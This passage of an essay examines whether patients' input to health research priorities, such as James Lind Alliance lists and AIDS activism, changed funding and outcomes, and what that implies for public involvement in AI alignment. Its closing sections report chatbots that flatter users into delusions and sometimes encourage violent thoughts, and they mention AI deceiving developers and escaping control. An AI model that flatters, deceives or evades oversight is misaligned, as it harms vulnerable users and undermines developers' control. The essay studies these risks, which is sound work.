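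Tatum compared priorities with one another and found that those ranked higher on a list were more likely to lead to funded research. So were priorities that called for evaluating a treatment, and those that specified all four parts of a clinical trial's question: the patients, the treatment, what to compare it with and the outcome to measure. For example, "How can we help people with eczema sleep?" has few of these parts, while "In children with eczema, does a cooling mattress reduce night-time waking more than an ordinary one?" has all four, and a researcher could start designing the study. Precise wording may have helped, but a question is also easier to word precisely when researchers have already thought about how to answer it.

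### Childhood cancer

In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) asked British funders for details of the childhood cancer projects they had supported between January 2020 and July 2025, and searched three funders' public databases. They found 452 studies worth £112.9 million from 30 funders. One researcher read the abstracts and matched each study's main and secondary aims to the childhood cancer partnership's 23 priorities. A second researcher independently coded a fifth of the studies and agreed with the first 88% of the time.

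The table gives results for the Top 10 and priority 11. Asterisks mark the five priorities that children and young people chose as their most important.

| Priority | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effective and kinder treatments | 365 | £94.2 million |
| 2. Why children develop cancer, and prevention* | 73 | £16.6 million |
| 3. Psychological, practical and financial support | 8 | £0.7 million |
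| 4. Faster diagnosis and start of treatment* | 15 | £2.6 million |
| 5. Why cancer returns, and how to prevent it | 44 | £9.6 million |
| 6. A better experience of being in hospital* | 0 | £0 |
| 7. Information for children and families | 7 | £1.0 million |
| 8. Effects on children's and families' lives after treatment | 14 | £1.8 million |
| 9. Treatment closer to home* | 3 | £0.2 million |
| 10. Links with chronic fatigue and chronic pain | 8 | £2.0 million |
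| 11. Emotional support* | 3 | £0.4 million |

The amounts overlap because a study can count under several priorities. A £1 million project on why leukaemia returns and how to treat it would add £1 million to both priority 1 and priority 5. The sums for all 23 priorities come to about £140 million, which is £27 million more than the funders awarded. Bish and colleagues say that priorities 1, 2 and 5 together accounted for approximately 80% of the funding, but in their own table priority 1 alone accounts for 83%. The three amounts add up to 107%, so the true share, with each study counted once, must be between 83% and 100%.

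A bigger problem is that priority 1 is so broad. Almost any laboratory study of a possible cancer drug could lead to a more effective or kinder treatment, and 85% of the studies under this priority were at that early stage, before tests in patients. Bish and colleagues had a category for studies that matched none of the 23 priorities, but no study fell into it. When every study matches the list, the matches can't show whether funders followed it. If an alignment panel's first priority were "make AI systems safer", every alignment study would match it too. Some of the grants were probably also awarded too early for the list to have influenced them, because the mapping begins in the year the partnership launched its first survey.

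The gaps are more informative than the matches. Five priorities received nothing, including the children's own first choice, a better experience of being in hospital. The partnership's examples were better food, internet access, toys and open visiting. The other four concerned:

- the move from children's to adult services
- the emotional wellbeing of staff
- the long-term effects of additional medicines, such as antibiotics and painkillers
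- living with a Hickman line, a tube that can stay in a child's vein for several months

Some of these requests may not need much research, since a hospital can buy better food or relax its visiting hours without running a trial. But the question about antibiotics and painkillers is a conventional medical one that researchers could study by following survivors over time, and nobody funded that either. The count may miss a few relevant projects because nine funders did not reply, eight declined to take part, and Bish and colleagues excluded general funding for research centres.

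The funders' view of their own work may be part of the explanation. After the partnership finished, representatives of 16 funding organisations met to discuss its priorities. What they believed their organisations were funding largely matched what they thought should be funded. Bish and colleagues wondered whether the representatives assumed that someone else was paying for the rest, or considered other subjects more important.

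### Before and after a list

A mapping is more useful if it also covers the years before a partnership publishes its list. Such earlier data exist for palliative care, which supports people with life-limiting illnesses. For *Does current palliative and end of life care research match the priorities* (2017), staff at the charity Marie Curie searched more than 14,000 British health research grants active in 2014. The palliative care partnership published its Top 10 in January 2015, so the list could not have influenced these grants. Of the partnership's 83 questions, four had no funding and another 15 had none that addressed them directly. Care outside working hours, which became the top priority, was one of the least studied subjects in the Top 10.

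*Setting research priorities for palliative and end-of-life care* (Hudson, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2026) reports that out-of-hours care has received £1.6 million in 11 grants since 2015, and that every top priority has received some funding. Marie Curie allocated more than £1 million to seven projects on out-of-hours care, according to Care Management Matters' *Straight Talk*. If these are among the 11 grants, one charity provided well over half of the money. This is the clearest sign of influence in any of the mappings, because few people were studying the subject before it topped the list, and a charity closely involved in the partnership then paid for research on it.

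The influence was still limited. Crooks and Best (2023), in *Addressing the Palliative and End of Life Care Research Priorities of Patients*, mapped grants that started between January 2015 and October 2022 against the top 11 priorities. According to Bish and colleagues, that analysis showed that out-of-hours care, the first priority, ranked only ninth in direct funding. End-of-life research had also doubled its share of British health research spending before the list existed, from 0.08% in 2004/05 to 0.16% in 2014, and palliative and end-of-life research had 0.23% in 2022. Some of the new grants might therefore have been made without the list, although general growth does not explain why Marie Curie chose this subject.

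Funding a question doesn't necessarily answer it. Hudson and colleagues found 464 systematic reviews relevant to the 83 questions from 2015, but these partly answered only 20 questions and fully answered none. The partnership repeated the exercise and presented a new list in February 2025, with out-of-hours care in ninth place. Marie Curie (2026) has since announced £500,000 for research on care in the community, including out-of-hours care.

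The new palliative care list also shows that a funder could follow a partnership's ranking and still miss what many people had asked for. Adequate pain relief came first in a survey with 626 responses from patients, carers, professionals and others, but a workshop of 20 people, 11 of them professionals, ranked it 22nd out of 24. A group of people with experience of serious illness or bereavement persuaded the partnership to promote all 24 priorities instead of the usual ten, partly so that pain relief would stay on the list.

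Mappings can use published studies instead of grants. In *Recent research in myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome*, Todhunter-Brown, Campbell and colleagues (2025) mapped research from 2018 to 2023 on ME/CFS, a long-term illness that causes severe exhaustion. They found "some, often limited, evidence" on every priority of the ME/CFS partnership. According to the summary in the Usher Institute's *Myalgic Encephalomyelitis / Chronic Fatigue Syndrome (ME/CFS)*, the mapping covered 639 studies. Of these, 53% were about the causes of the illness, and fewer were about diagnosis or possible treatments.

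This map is a good guide to what researchers still need to study, but it is a poor test of the partnership's influence. Published studies usually report work funded years earlier, and the map covers research from many countries whose funders may never have heard of a British list. "Some evidence" is also a low standard, since one small study could meet it.

### Why some lists had an effect

Mappings show where money went but not why. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, interviewed 20 people who together knew about 25 partnerships. Thirteen, mostly from charities and universities, had led a partnership, and three were researchers who had worked with a finished list. Staley and Crowe had both worked on partnerships, so they had little reason to play down the partnerships' successes.

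A list did better when an organisation with money or influence supported it. One interviewee had led two partnerships, on eczema and on cellulitis, a skin infection. The Eczema Society supported the eczema list, but cellulitis had no organisation of its own, and too few people remained to promote its list once the partnership ended. Charities that fund research could also pay for studies themselves or issue funding calls on the listed topics. At one charity, the trustees now expect staff to report progress against the ten priorities. But every charity interviewed also funded work outside its list, and one university-based interviewee argued that some basic science that would never come up in a partnership could still be essential to medical progress.

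Money was not enough unless someone also found out which parts of a broad topic remained unanswered, narrowed it to a question that a study could answer and designed the project. One funder issued a call on a priority without speaking to the partnership, and worded it so badly that no one could write a proposal, so the question went unfunded. In another case, the NIHR invited researchers to survey how the health service manages continence problems in disabled children. Parents helping a team with its application pointed out that such a survey would miss everything families do for themselves. The team put this into its proposal and won the grant, and two of the parents became co-investigators. Few of the partnerships had involved patients or carers in turning topics into studies, which surprised Staley and colleagues.

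Some funding calls attracted few good applications because researchers lacked the skills or the interest. Charities responded by bringing researchers together before offering money. The MS Society, for example, worked with research groups to plan a clinical trial, which an American charity eventually funded.

Funders also weighed the lists against their remit, current scientific and government priorities, reviewers' opinions and their budget. One said that another funder is "often" the best one for a piece of research. Inviting funders to a partnership's meetings did not change their decisions, though it could start a relationship. Partnerships achieved more by working with funders after the list was finished. For example, incontinence appeared on several lists, and Parkinson's UK worked with Marie Curie and other charities to develop a call for research on it.

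In the Lyme disease partnership, researchers rejected the exercise itself. Lyme disease is an infection spread by ticks, and doctors disagree about the origin and treatment of its chronic form. Lyme Disease Action, the patient organisation that led the partnership, could not persuade any clinical researchers to join the steering group. Its representative told Staley and colleagues that some researchers seemed to feel the partnership "shouldn't even be happening". Seven years later, no UK research had addressed any of the priorities, although there was some interest abroad. This account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, and the researchers may have had scientific reasons for staying away. Still, a committed sponsor and a finished list were not enough without people willing to do the research.

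Researchers who did use the lists seldom seem to have changed direction. Staley and colleagues heard of nobody who had altered their plans to take up a priority, or dropped a subject because it was missing from a Top 10. Researchers tended to cite a list in support of a study they already intended to do. The sample included too few researchers to show that lists never change anyone's plans. Some interviewees said that a list had given them the confidence to keep applying for a grant, so it may have helped a study to happen without supplying the idea. Staley and Crowe suspected in *More than a Top 10* (2019), an earlier report on the same interviews, that funders, too, sometimes use the priorities to justify existing plans. Some of Tatum's 17% may be research that was already planned.

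### Which requests get through

Requests are most likely to be funded when they resemble work that researchers already do, such as developing new cancer treatments. Tatum found that priorities about evaluating treatments were more likely to receive funding. Requests about everyday care and support are funded less often. In the childhood cancer mapping, hospital life and the move to adult services received no funding, and no palliative care grant in 2014 directly addressed the partnership's questions about bereavement. Bish and colleagues cite a study of type 1 diabetes by Boddy and colleagues, which found no funding for research on the psychological and social effects of living with the disease.

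The same contrast appears across British health research. Crocker and colleagues classified 43% of the priorities published between 2016 and 2020 as about managing illness and 19% as about health and social care services, but both subjects received a much smaller share of research spending. Fewer than 1% concerned the basic workings of the body or other "underpinning" research, which received a far larger share. Some of this gap is deliberate, because the Alliance used to exclude questions about causes, reasoning that funders already concentrated on them. Laboratory work can also cost more than interviews with families, so spending exaggerates the difference. But cost can't explain why the childhood cancer mapping found 365 studies on treatment and none on being in hospital.

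Out-of-hours palliative care is an exception to this pattern, since it is a question about services that received money, and it had a charity willing to pay. Ownership of the priorities seems to matter at least as much in a case where patients had no part in choosing them. Paediatric Emergency Research UK and Ireland, a network that runs studies of emergency care for children, compiled a list of priorities in 2015 by surveying its own members. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that multi-hospital studies have since addressed most of those priorities.

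This is a much better record than 17%, although the network was describing its own achievements and may have used a looser standard than Tatum's. Critics who think participation changes little without power would say the list succeeded because the people who wrote it also ran the studies. People who would leave the choice to researchers could say the members knew which questions they could study. Both explanations are probably partly right, and both suggest that a list from outsiders needs either its own budget or early help from people who could carry out the research.

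Tatum found that precise questions did better, but the broadest childhood cancer priority attracted by far the most money. These findings are compatible, because a precise question gives a funder something to commission, while a broad one is easy to match with studies that were going ahead anyway. Several of Staley and colleagues' interviewees worried that applicants would exploit this by presenting a favourite project as addressing a broad priority. Some charities ask applicants to tick a box if their project addresses a priority, and assume that the patients and carers who review the applications will notice a false claim. The charities did not know how reviewers checked in practice.

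## Has patient involvement led to better research and treatment?

By Tatum's count, only about one patient priority in six leads to funded research, and a funded study may find nothing useful or something researchers would have discovered anyway. To show that involvement improved treatment, someone would have to trace a change patients made to a study's question or method to a result that helped people. AIDS activism in the United States is the best documented attempt by patients to change research, partly because the activists gained far more influence than patients usually have.

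### What AIDS activists changed

In the 1980s, people with AIDS had few treatments, and many joined clinical trials because it was the only way to get a promising drug. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how a small group of activists, many from the protest organisation ACT UP, taught themselves enough medicine to argue with the people who designed those trials. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

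The activists also understood better than the researchers how patients behaved in trials. Researchers wanted groups of similar patients, so that differences between them would not obscure the effect of a drug. They therefore excluded many people who had taken other medicines, and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took them during the trial. But these rules made the data less reliable, because some patients lied to get in or secretly broke the rules once they were in. Others put off treatment so that they would still be eligible when a better trial came along.

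The activists drew on a distinction that Alvan Feinstein, an authority on clinical trials at Yale, had made in 1983 between "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups and strict rules, and "pragmatic" ones, which include the variety of patients and treatments that doctors see in practice. They argued for pragmatic trials, found allies among statisticians and community doctors, and won support for several changes. Trials admitted a wider range of people and let them take other medicines. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) describes one rule that only some patients would have noticed. Trials routinely excluded anyone with raised liver enzymes, which shut out many people with haemophilia because they often have liver disease. An activist with haemophilia campaigned to relax the rule.

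Protest helped the activists get a hearing. More than 1,000 people demonstrated in 1988 at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and again in 1990 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. Activists also had leverage because researchers needed patients to join their trials and follow instructions. They eventually became full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and Epstein reports that their votes on review committees helped determine which studies were funded. This supports the view that lay people need power to change an agenda. But knowledge mattered too, because researchers found it hard to dismiss activists who could discuss the science.

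The activists had less to contribute to laboratory research. In 1992, Harrington and a fellow activist, Gregg Gonsalves, read every AIDS grant the NIH had made and published a critique of the whole programme. Senator Ted Kennedy used it as the basis for an amendment that called for a stronger office to coordinate AIDS research. However, Harrington and Gonsalves acknowledged that activists' expertise in clinical trials came from lived experience, and that most activists had no such experience of basic science. According to Epstein, activists were still useful as go-betweens, telling researchers about relevant work in other specialities. In 1994, the head of the AIDS research office announced that he would move money from clinical trials to basic research, as the activists had wanted. Many leading scientists were asking for the same thing, so he might well have done this without the activists.

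### The dispute over early approval

The activists' most controversial success was getting drugs to patients before trials had shown that they worked. Under a scheme called parallel track, companies gave experimental drugs to people outside trials, and 16,000 people received the drug ddI this way. The FDA then approved ddI in 1991 based on a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The marker was the count of CD4 cells, immune cells that people lose as the disease progresses. After eight weeks, the count had risen by about 15 cells per cubic millimetre of blood in people who switched to ddI, but kept falling in those who stayed on the older drug AZT.

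In 1992, the FDA formalized this as accelerated approval, which required companies to prove later that their drugs help patients. According to Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20*, the new rules seemed like a great victory for activists. Final results for ddI confirmed a modest benefit that year, but two trials in 1993 cast doubt on the marker.

The first, a European trial called Concorde, compared 877 people who started AZT immediately with 872 who were supposed to wait for symptoms. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but three-year survival was 92% in that group and 93% in the other. However, 282 people in the second group switched to AZT during the trial, which could have hidden a benefit. The second trial tested AZT together with ddC, a combination that the FDA had already approved. It raised CD4 counts more than either drug alone, but 39% of the people who took both drugs progressed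 to serious illness or death, compared with 42% on AZT and 43% on ddC. These differences were not statistically significant. Patients and doctors had been relying on CD4 counts, which could improve without any clear gain in health.

Some activists now turned against quick approval. *Access Versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996) tells the story from the side of the Treatment Action Group, which Harrington helped form after a split in ACT UP. He accuses Hoffmann-La Roche, the maker of ddC, of never carrying out the follow-up studies it had promised. In 1994, the company prepared to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, a new drug that fewer than 300 patients had taken, none of them for as long as six months. Harrington's group and three other organisations asked the FDA not to invite an application yet. Scores of other activists denounced the group at a two-day hearing that September. The Los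 Angeles Times (1994) reported that the activist community still supported accelerated approval, although some members were increasingly unhappy about the missing evidence.

Both camps could claim to speak for patients. Harrington thought the activists who demanded access had unusually good doctors and information, whereas most people with HIV needed to know whether an expensive and toxic drug was worth taking. Someone with months to live and no other options might reasonably have disagreed. A funder that consulted only one of these groups would not have learned that patients disagreed.

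The dispute seems to have improved the next trials. Roche doubled the size of one saquinavir trial from 1,500 to 3,000 people. Abbott tested its drug ritonavir in a trial that Harrington says his group designed. Patients could take any of the older drugs they wanted, along with either ritonavir or a placebo. Epstein reports that among the 1,090 patients, 4.8% of those on ritonavir died, compared with 8.4% of those on the placebo. This 43% reduction in the death rate was much clearer evidence for doctors than a change in CD4 counts would have been. But saquinavir also prolonged the lives of people with advanced AIDS when they took it with an older drug, so a long delay in approving it could have led to more deaths.

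Without the activists, companies would still have developed these drugs, which came from laboratory research on the virus's proteins, and would have had to test them somehow. The activists probably had more effect on who could join the trials, how soon other patients got the drugs and how much researchers learned from the trials. Robert Gallo, a leading AIDS researcher, said that he probably would not have had four drugs in clinical trials without their influence. His remark is one of the few direct statements about what would have happened without them, but it is only his impression. The main accounts also come from people friendly to the movement. Epstein acknowledges strong sympathies for it, and Harrington was one of its leaders.

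### Breathing exercises, fatigue and genes

Smaller cases are easier to trace from request to result. The asthma partnership made breathing exercises a priority in 2007, and the NIHR later funded a large trial of them. Anne Bruton, Mike Thomas and colleagues recruited 655 adults whose asthma affected their lives despite treatment. They randomly assigned each person to learn the exercises from a physiotherapist, learn them from a DVD and booklet, or receive usual care.

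The study, published in 2018, measured quality of life on a scale from 1 to 7. After a year, the DVD group scored 0.28 points higher than the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.44), and the physiotherapy group scored 0.24 points higher (0.04 to 0.44). Asthma researchers usually treat 0.5 points as the smallest difference that matters to a patient, so the average benefit was small. The exercises did not improve lung function or reduce airway inflammation. But the DVD is cheap, and it improved quality of life about as much as physiotherapy did.

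Holgate credited the partnership with revealing how much support there was for research on breathing retraining, but researchers already had the idea. Thomas had published a trial with 33 patients in 2003. The partnership probably helped the treatment, which had no manufacturer behind it, get funding for a trial about 20 times as large.

Patients can also change what researchers measure. OMERACT is a series of conferences, first held in 1992, where specialists agree on which outcomes rheumatology trials should report. Their standard list for rheumatoid arthritis included pain, swollen joints and disability, but not fatigue. Patients first joined the discussions in 2002 and told the specialists that fatigue was a major part of the disease. In 2006, the conference recommended that rheumatoid arthritis trials measure fatigue whenever possible.

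A change like this can affect many studies at once, because any trial of an arthritis drug can then show whether the drug reduces fatigue. Fatigue also became a target for treatment. In 2019, Sarah Hewlett and colleagues reported a trial in which nurses and occupational therapists ran group courses on managing it. After 26 weeks, patients who took the course rated the impact of fatigue 0.59 points lower on a ten-point scale than patients who received only usual care and a booklet (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.11). The improvement was modest, but it was in a symptom that patients had asked researchers to take seriously.

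Some of this would probably have happened without patients at OMERACT, since a few researchers were already studying fatigue in the 1990s. But specialists had left it off the standard list for a decade, then recommended it within four years of patients' arrival. The timing is good evidence that patients at least sped up the change. It is weaker evidence that they caused Hewlett's trial, which came 13 years after the recommendation and depended on many other decisions.

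DecodeME, a genetic study of ME/CFS, went further by having patients help run the research. Scientists at the University of Edinburgh planned it with patients and the charity Action for M.E. Participants answered a questionnaire and posted a saliva sample from home, so people too ill to travel could take part. In August 2025, the team reported a comparison of DNA from 15,579 people with ME/CFS and 259,909 people from the general population, all of European ancestry.

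The team found eight regions of the genome where particular variants were more common among people with the illness. Three of the regions lie near genes involved in the response to infection, and many patients say their illness began with an infection. Data from other groups of patients gave some support to four of the eight. Each variant has only a small effect on a person's risk. The findings give researchers places to look for a cause but have not yet led to a test or a treatment.

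The ME/CFS partnership cannot take credit for DecodeME, which funders approved in 2020, two years before the partnership published its list. Researchers had already proposed a large genetic study in 2016, but some patients opposed it and it failed to win funding. Scientists might therefore have tried again without patients as partners. They would probably have had more trouble recruiting so many people, because many patients distrusted researchers after years of argument about whether the illness was psychological.

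### What happens when researchers pool the evidence

Individual cases can be misleading because people tend to write about the successful ones. Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention*, looked for every study that had compared recruitment to a clinical trial, or retention of its participants, with and without involvement, and found 26. Recruitment is worth measuring because many trials miss their targets, and a trial with too few participants may be inconclusive.

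Crocker and colleagues combined seven randomised studies in their main analysis. Involvement raised the odds of enrolling by 16%, an odds ratio of 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34), where 1 would mean no difference. If 100 out of 1,000 patients would normally join a trial, about 114 would join with involvement, though the true number could plausibly be from 101 to 130. There was too little evidence to say whether involvement kept people in trials. The odds ratio for retention was also 1.16, but the interval ran from 0.33 to 4.14, so involvement could have greatly improved retention or seriously harmed it.

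Adding the non-randomised studies raised the odds ratio for enrolment to 1.87 (1.25 to 2.80). These studies were much less reliable, and their results varied widely. In one, members of Catholic churches designed and led the recruitment of Mexican Americans for a diabetes prevention trial, and some of these recruiters were at high risk of the disease. The odds of enrolling were more than 13 times as high as with the researchers' own methods. In another, churches tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes, and the odds of enrolling were less than half as high as with recruitment through the health system. The researchers suspected that people did not want others in their congregation to know about their illness.

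Crocker and colleagues also found that involvement worked better when it included someone with lived experience of the condition. The odds ratio was 3.14 (1.89 to 5.22) in those studies and 1.07 (0.74 to 1.53) in the rest. If lived experience explains the difference, that would be a good reason to invite patients rather than general members of the public. But the comparison was exploratory and included the weaker studies, and projects that recruited people with lived experience may have differed in other ways, such as having more money or closer links with the community.

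We can learn little from the pooled figures about involving patients in choosing research questions. In the randomised studies, patients or lay people mostly helped to write or present information about a trial that researchers had already designed. Nearly all of these projects also included something else, such as a professionally made video, which may have produced part of the effect. One non-randomised study counted as involvement only because it asked women in a health study to recruit their husbands. Crocker and colleagues thought that earlier involvement might have a larger effect, which is plausible, but they found no study that had measured how recruitment changed when patients helped to develop the question or design the trial.

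Telling people about patient involvement does not seem to help recruitment by itself. *The impact of advertising patient and public involvement on trial recruitment* (Hughes-Morley, Hann and colleagues, 2016) tested this within a trial for people with severe mental illness. Patients and carers had helped plan and run the trial, and they helped design a colourful leaflet describing their role. Invitations went to 8,182 people through 34 community mental health teams, and the researchers randomly chose which teams would include the leaflet.

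Of the people who received the leaflet, 4% enrolled, compared with 5.3% of those who did not receive it. After adjustment for differences between the teams, the odds ratio was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.07), so the leaflet may have made no difference or put some people off. Hughes-Morley and colleagues suggest that many people never read it, or that some thought a trial with so much patient involvement looked unprofessional. The trial tested only the effect of advertising patient involvement, because both groups were invited to the same study, with the same patients involved in running it.

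The result is also relevant to the fear that an organisation can win trust just by announcing that it has consulted people. In an earlier survey, 44% of the British public said they would be more likely to join a trial if patients had helped to design it, but people deciding whether to join a real trial did not respond that way. But joining a trial is a much bigger commitment than thinking well of a company, so an announcement could still improve a company's reputation.

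### How rarely anyone measures health

Higher recruitment doesn't necessarily lead to better health, and few studies measure whether involvement improved patients' health. Wearn, Brennan‐Tovey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Process and Outcomes of Public Involvement*, searched for British evaluations of involvement in applied health and social care research from 2006 to 2024 and found 19. All but one used only qualitative evidence, such as interviews and focus groups, and none specifically evaluated outcomes. In 12, researchers or members of the public described changes they believed involvement had caused. The review excluded clinical research such as drug trials, so it would have missed some of the work most likely to record patients' health.

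Research on involvement in running health services has some of the same problems. *Patient and public involvement in healthcare* (Bergholtz, Wolf and colleagues, 2024) mapped 37 systematic reviews of such involvement, excluding involvement in research. Some reviews reported effects on health, but the gap they mentioned most often was a shortage of rigorous, repeatable, long-term studies. The next most common was a lack of evidence on costs.

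Part of the reason is that few evaluations last long enough to measure whether patients benefit. The question about breathing exercises took about ten years to get from a priority list to a published result, and doctors then had to start offering the exercises before many patients could benefit. Even in a long enough evaluation, it would be hard to separate the effect of the patients who chose the question from the effects of the researchers who answered it.

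### Whether involvement has to improve results

Many supporters think involvement shouldn't be judged by its results alone. Crocker and colleagues distinguish the claim that involvement improves research from the moral argument that people who pay for research or live with its consequences should have a say in it. Nobody would abolish elections because a trial found that voters chose no better than officials. Supporters can also complain of a double standard, since researchers have never had to prove in a trial that their own choice of questions leads to better health.

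The moral argument is a good reason to give people a say, but it does not show that a particular panel gives them one. The public partners in Wearn and colleagues' review valued seeing and contributing to change, but some also described frustration, disappointment and emotional strain from taking part. A panel that takes up patients' time and changes nothing fails by the moral standard as well, and someone has to look at its effects to find that out.

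Patients who have no part in research decisions also have a moral claim, because they need research that leads to treatments that work. The Treatment Action Group took this view when it questioned rules that its own movement had fought for. Evidence about results also helps people choose between forms of involvement. Both church projects respected the idea that communities should have a part in research, but one found many more participants and the other found fewer.

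The complaint about a double standard is fair, and a funder could respond by testing both methods. In one funding round, it could choose half the topics with patients' help and half without, using the same budget. Years later, doctors and patients who did not know how the funder had chosen each topic could judge which studies had improved treatment.

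## Does the medical evidence apply to a field without patients?

Patients improved some medical studies because they knew what it was like to be ill. They also wanted the research to succeed, and researchers could not run trials without them. No group in alignment meets all three conditions. Some people have experienced one kind of AI failure, and everyone has a stake in failures that have not happened yet. The relevance of the medical results therefore depends on who takes part and which problem they consider.

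### People harmed by chatbots

The closest equivalent to patients may be people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Their experience is relevant to alignment because developers train chatbots partly on people's approval. This training may lead a model to agree with users even when they are losing touch with reality, which no developer intended.

Some of these people have found one another through the Human Line Project, a support group that Etienne Brisson started in Quebec in 2025. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he messaged about 25 people in the first week. Around ten answered, and between them they reported six deaths or hospitalisations. People who answer such a message are unlikely to be typical users, so the figure can't show how common the harm is. Early members studied transcripts and taught themselves how language models work, much as the AIDS activists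 had taught themselves medicine. The group now concentrates on peer support, but its moderators have invited researchers to contact members who want to share their stories.

Members have already supplied researchers with data. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The Logic (2026) reports that the Human Line Project provided much of the material. All 19 had expressed kinship with or romantic interest in their chatbots, and believed the chatbots could perceive or feel things. The chatbots showed signs of delusion in nearly half of the conversations. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or helped them in a third of cases, according to Futurism, although such exchanges were unusual.

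An AI company holds far more conversations than any support group, but it usually can't tell what happened to a user afterwards. The group's members and their families can connect a conversation to a hospital stay. This also gives them some bargaining power, which most lay people lack in alignment. A group that holds chat logs could set conditions for sharing them, such as a say in what researchers look for, much as the Māori speakers kept control of their recordings.

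So far, members seem to have provided material more than research questions, but they have ideas that researchers could test. In The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, an organiser named Brooks distinguishes three kinds of delusion in the group. Some concern mathematics and logic. Others are spiritual and harder to disprove. In the rest, the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict and feeds a sense of persecution. If Brooks is right, a developer that tests only whether a model corrects bad mathematics could miss the other two kinds. Brisson hopes to work with universities, but he was paying for the group himself and expected that he could do so for only about another year and a half.

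Reports of harm from nineteen people can't establish how often chatbots cause it, or whether chatbots caused it in these cases. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman with no history of psychosis who had other risk factors, including lack of sleep and prescribed stimulants. Some people like her might have become ill without a chatbot, but later or less severely. ChatGPT told her that a "full consciousness download" of her brother was impossible, but her logs show that it also reflected her delusions back to her. A tester who saw only the warning would have thought the chatbot was working properly.

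Lived experience is also harder to use as evidence in these cases than in most of medicine. An arthritis patient knows that a joint hurts, but someone in the middle of a delusion may think the chatbot is wonderful. Relatives may notice the problem first, and users may understand it only when they later reread the conversation. A panel on this subject would therefore need family members, people who have recovered, and access to the chat logs.

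### Workers, users and everyone else

Workers who supervise AI agents know what supervision is like on a busy day. A researcher who designs a monitor may assume that someone will investigate every alarm, but the person who receives the alarms may know that after ten false ones, everybody clicks "approve" without reading. AIDS patients had similar knowledge about drug trials, whose designers assumed that participants would follow the rules. Alignment researchers already work on how to supervise AI agents, so they could immediately use what these workers know.

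Workers whom AI systems judge can raise a question that alignment researchers could easily overlook, which is whose intentions the systems should serve. Suppose a warehouse's software marks a woman as idle while she is helping an injured colleague. She knows the record is wrong, and her employer may not. But if the employer wanted to penalise every pause, the software did what the employer intended. Research that made it follow instructions more faithfully would not help her and might make her job worse. However, a law or a union agreement might settle whose intentions the software should serve faster than research could.

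Ordinary users know what they meant when they asked for something, and alignment research depends on that information. Developers already collect users' ratings, but people often rate an answer before they know how good it was. Someone who left a job on a chatbot's advice can judge the advice much better six months later. Users could identify which kinds of advice take time to judge, and researchers could then ask people about that advice again later.

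People who never use AI can still be affected by it, for instance when a landlord's software rejects them as tenants. They may not know that AI was involved, so they often can't say what went wrong. Their claim to a say in research rests more on consent than on what they know. Future people have the same claim, but nobody can consult them. A panel member could argue on their behalf, though they would have to guess what future people would want.

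None of these people has experienced the failure that worries many alignment researchers most, a highly capable system deceiving its developers and escaping their control. On this problem, lay people would have to contribute something other than experience, such as a judgement about which risks matter most. A few technical fields have asked lay people for contributions of this kind.

### A £15 million call for nanomedicine

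In 2008, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UK's lead funder of nanotechnology, was preparing a £15 million call for research proposals on its medical uses. Nanotechnology works with structures a few billionths of a metre across. The subject was too broad for one call, so EPSRC wanted to choose one or two areas. Many of the possible treatments did not exist yet, so patients had no experience of them.

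*Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an article on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, describes how EPSRC made the choice. Consultations with academics, clinicians and industry produced six possible areas. In spring 2008, a research company held two workshops each in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. Each workshop had 22 lay participants, selected for demographic balance. An expert committee approved the written information. Scientists, social scientists and EPSRC staff attended, and many participants took the staff's presence as a sign that the council was serious.

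The participants saw advantages and drawbacks in every area, but they had clear preferences:

| Area | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Prevention and early diagnosis | First choice, because early information would let people change how they live |
| Delivering drugs to the right part of the body | Second choice, because serious diseases could be treated with fewer side effects |
| Controlling germs, for example with antimicrobial surfaces | Lower priority |
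| Materials that help the body to regenerate | Lower priority |
| Discovering new drugs | Lower priority, partly because drug companies seemed likely to benefit most |
| "Theranostics", which combines diagnosis and treatment in one device | The most misgivings, because it could take control away from patients |

An advisory team of about a dozen nanotechnology experts then made the final recommendation, choosing the public's top two areas. EPSRC announced the call in June.

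Theranostics would put a small device in the body to measure chemical levels and adjust treatment automatically. Jones, who advised EPSRC, told Times Higher Education that scientists were "really excited" about it, but that the public thought it gave too much control to a gadget. The public objected to the device's purpose, which people could do without knowing whether the device would work. *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Jones, 2008) suggests that similar worries about control might arise with other technologies, such as autonomous cars. They could also arise with AI agents that act without asking.

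The interview appeared in August in Corbyn (2008), *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, which reported that EPSRC had declined to fund some nanotechnology research largely because of public objections. Blackwell, EPSRC's senior manager for nanotechnology, wrote to the magazine to correct this. EPSRC had chosen priorities for one funding call, with advice from researchers and users of research as well as the public, and it still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit.

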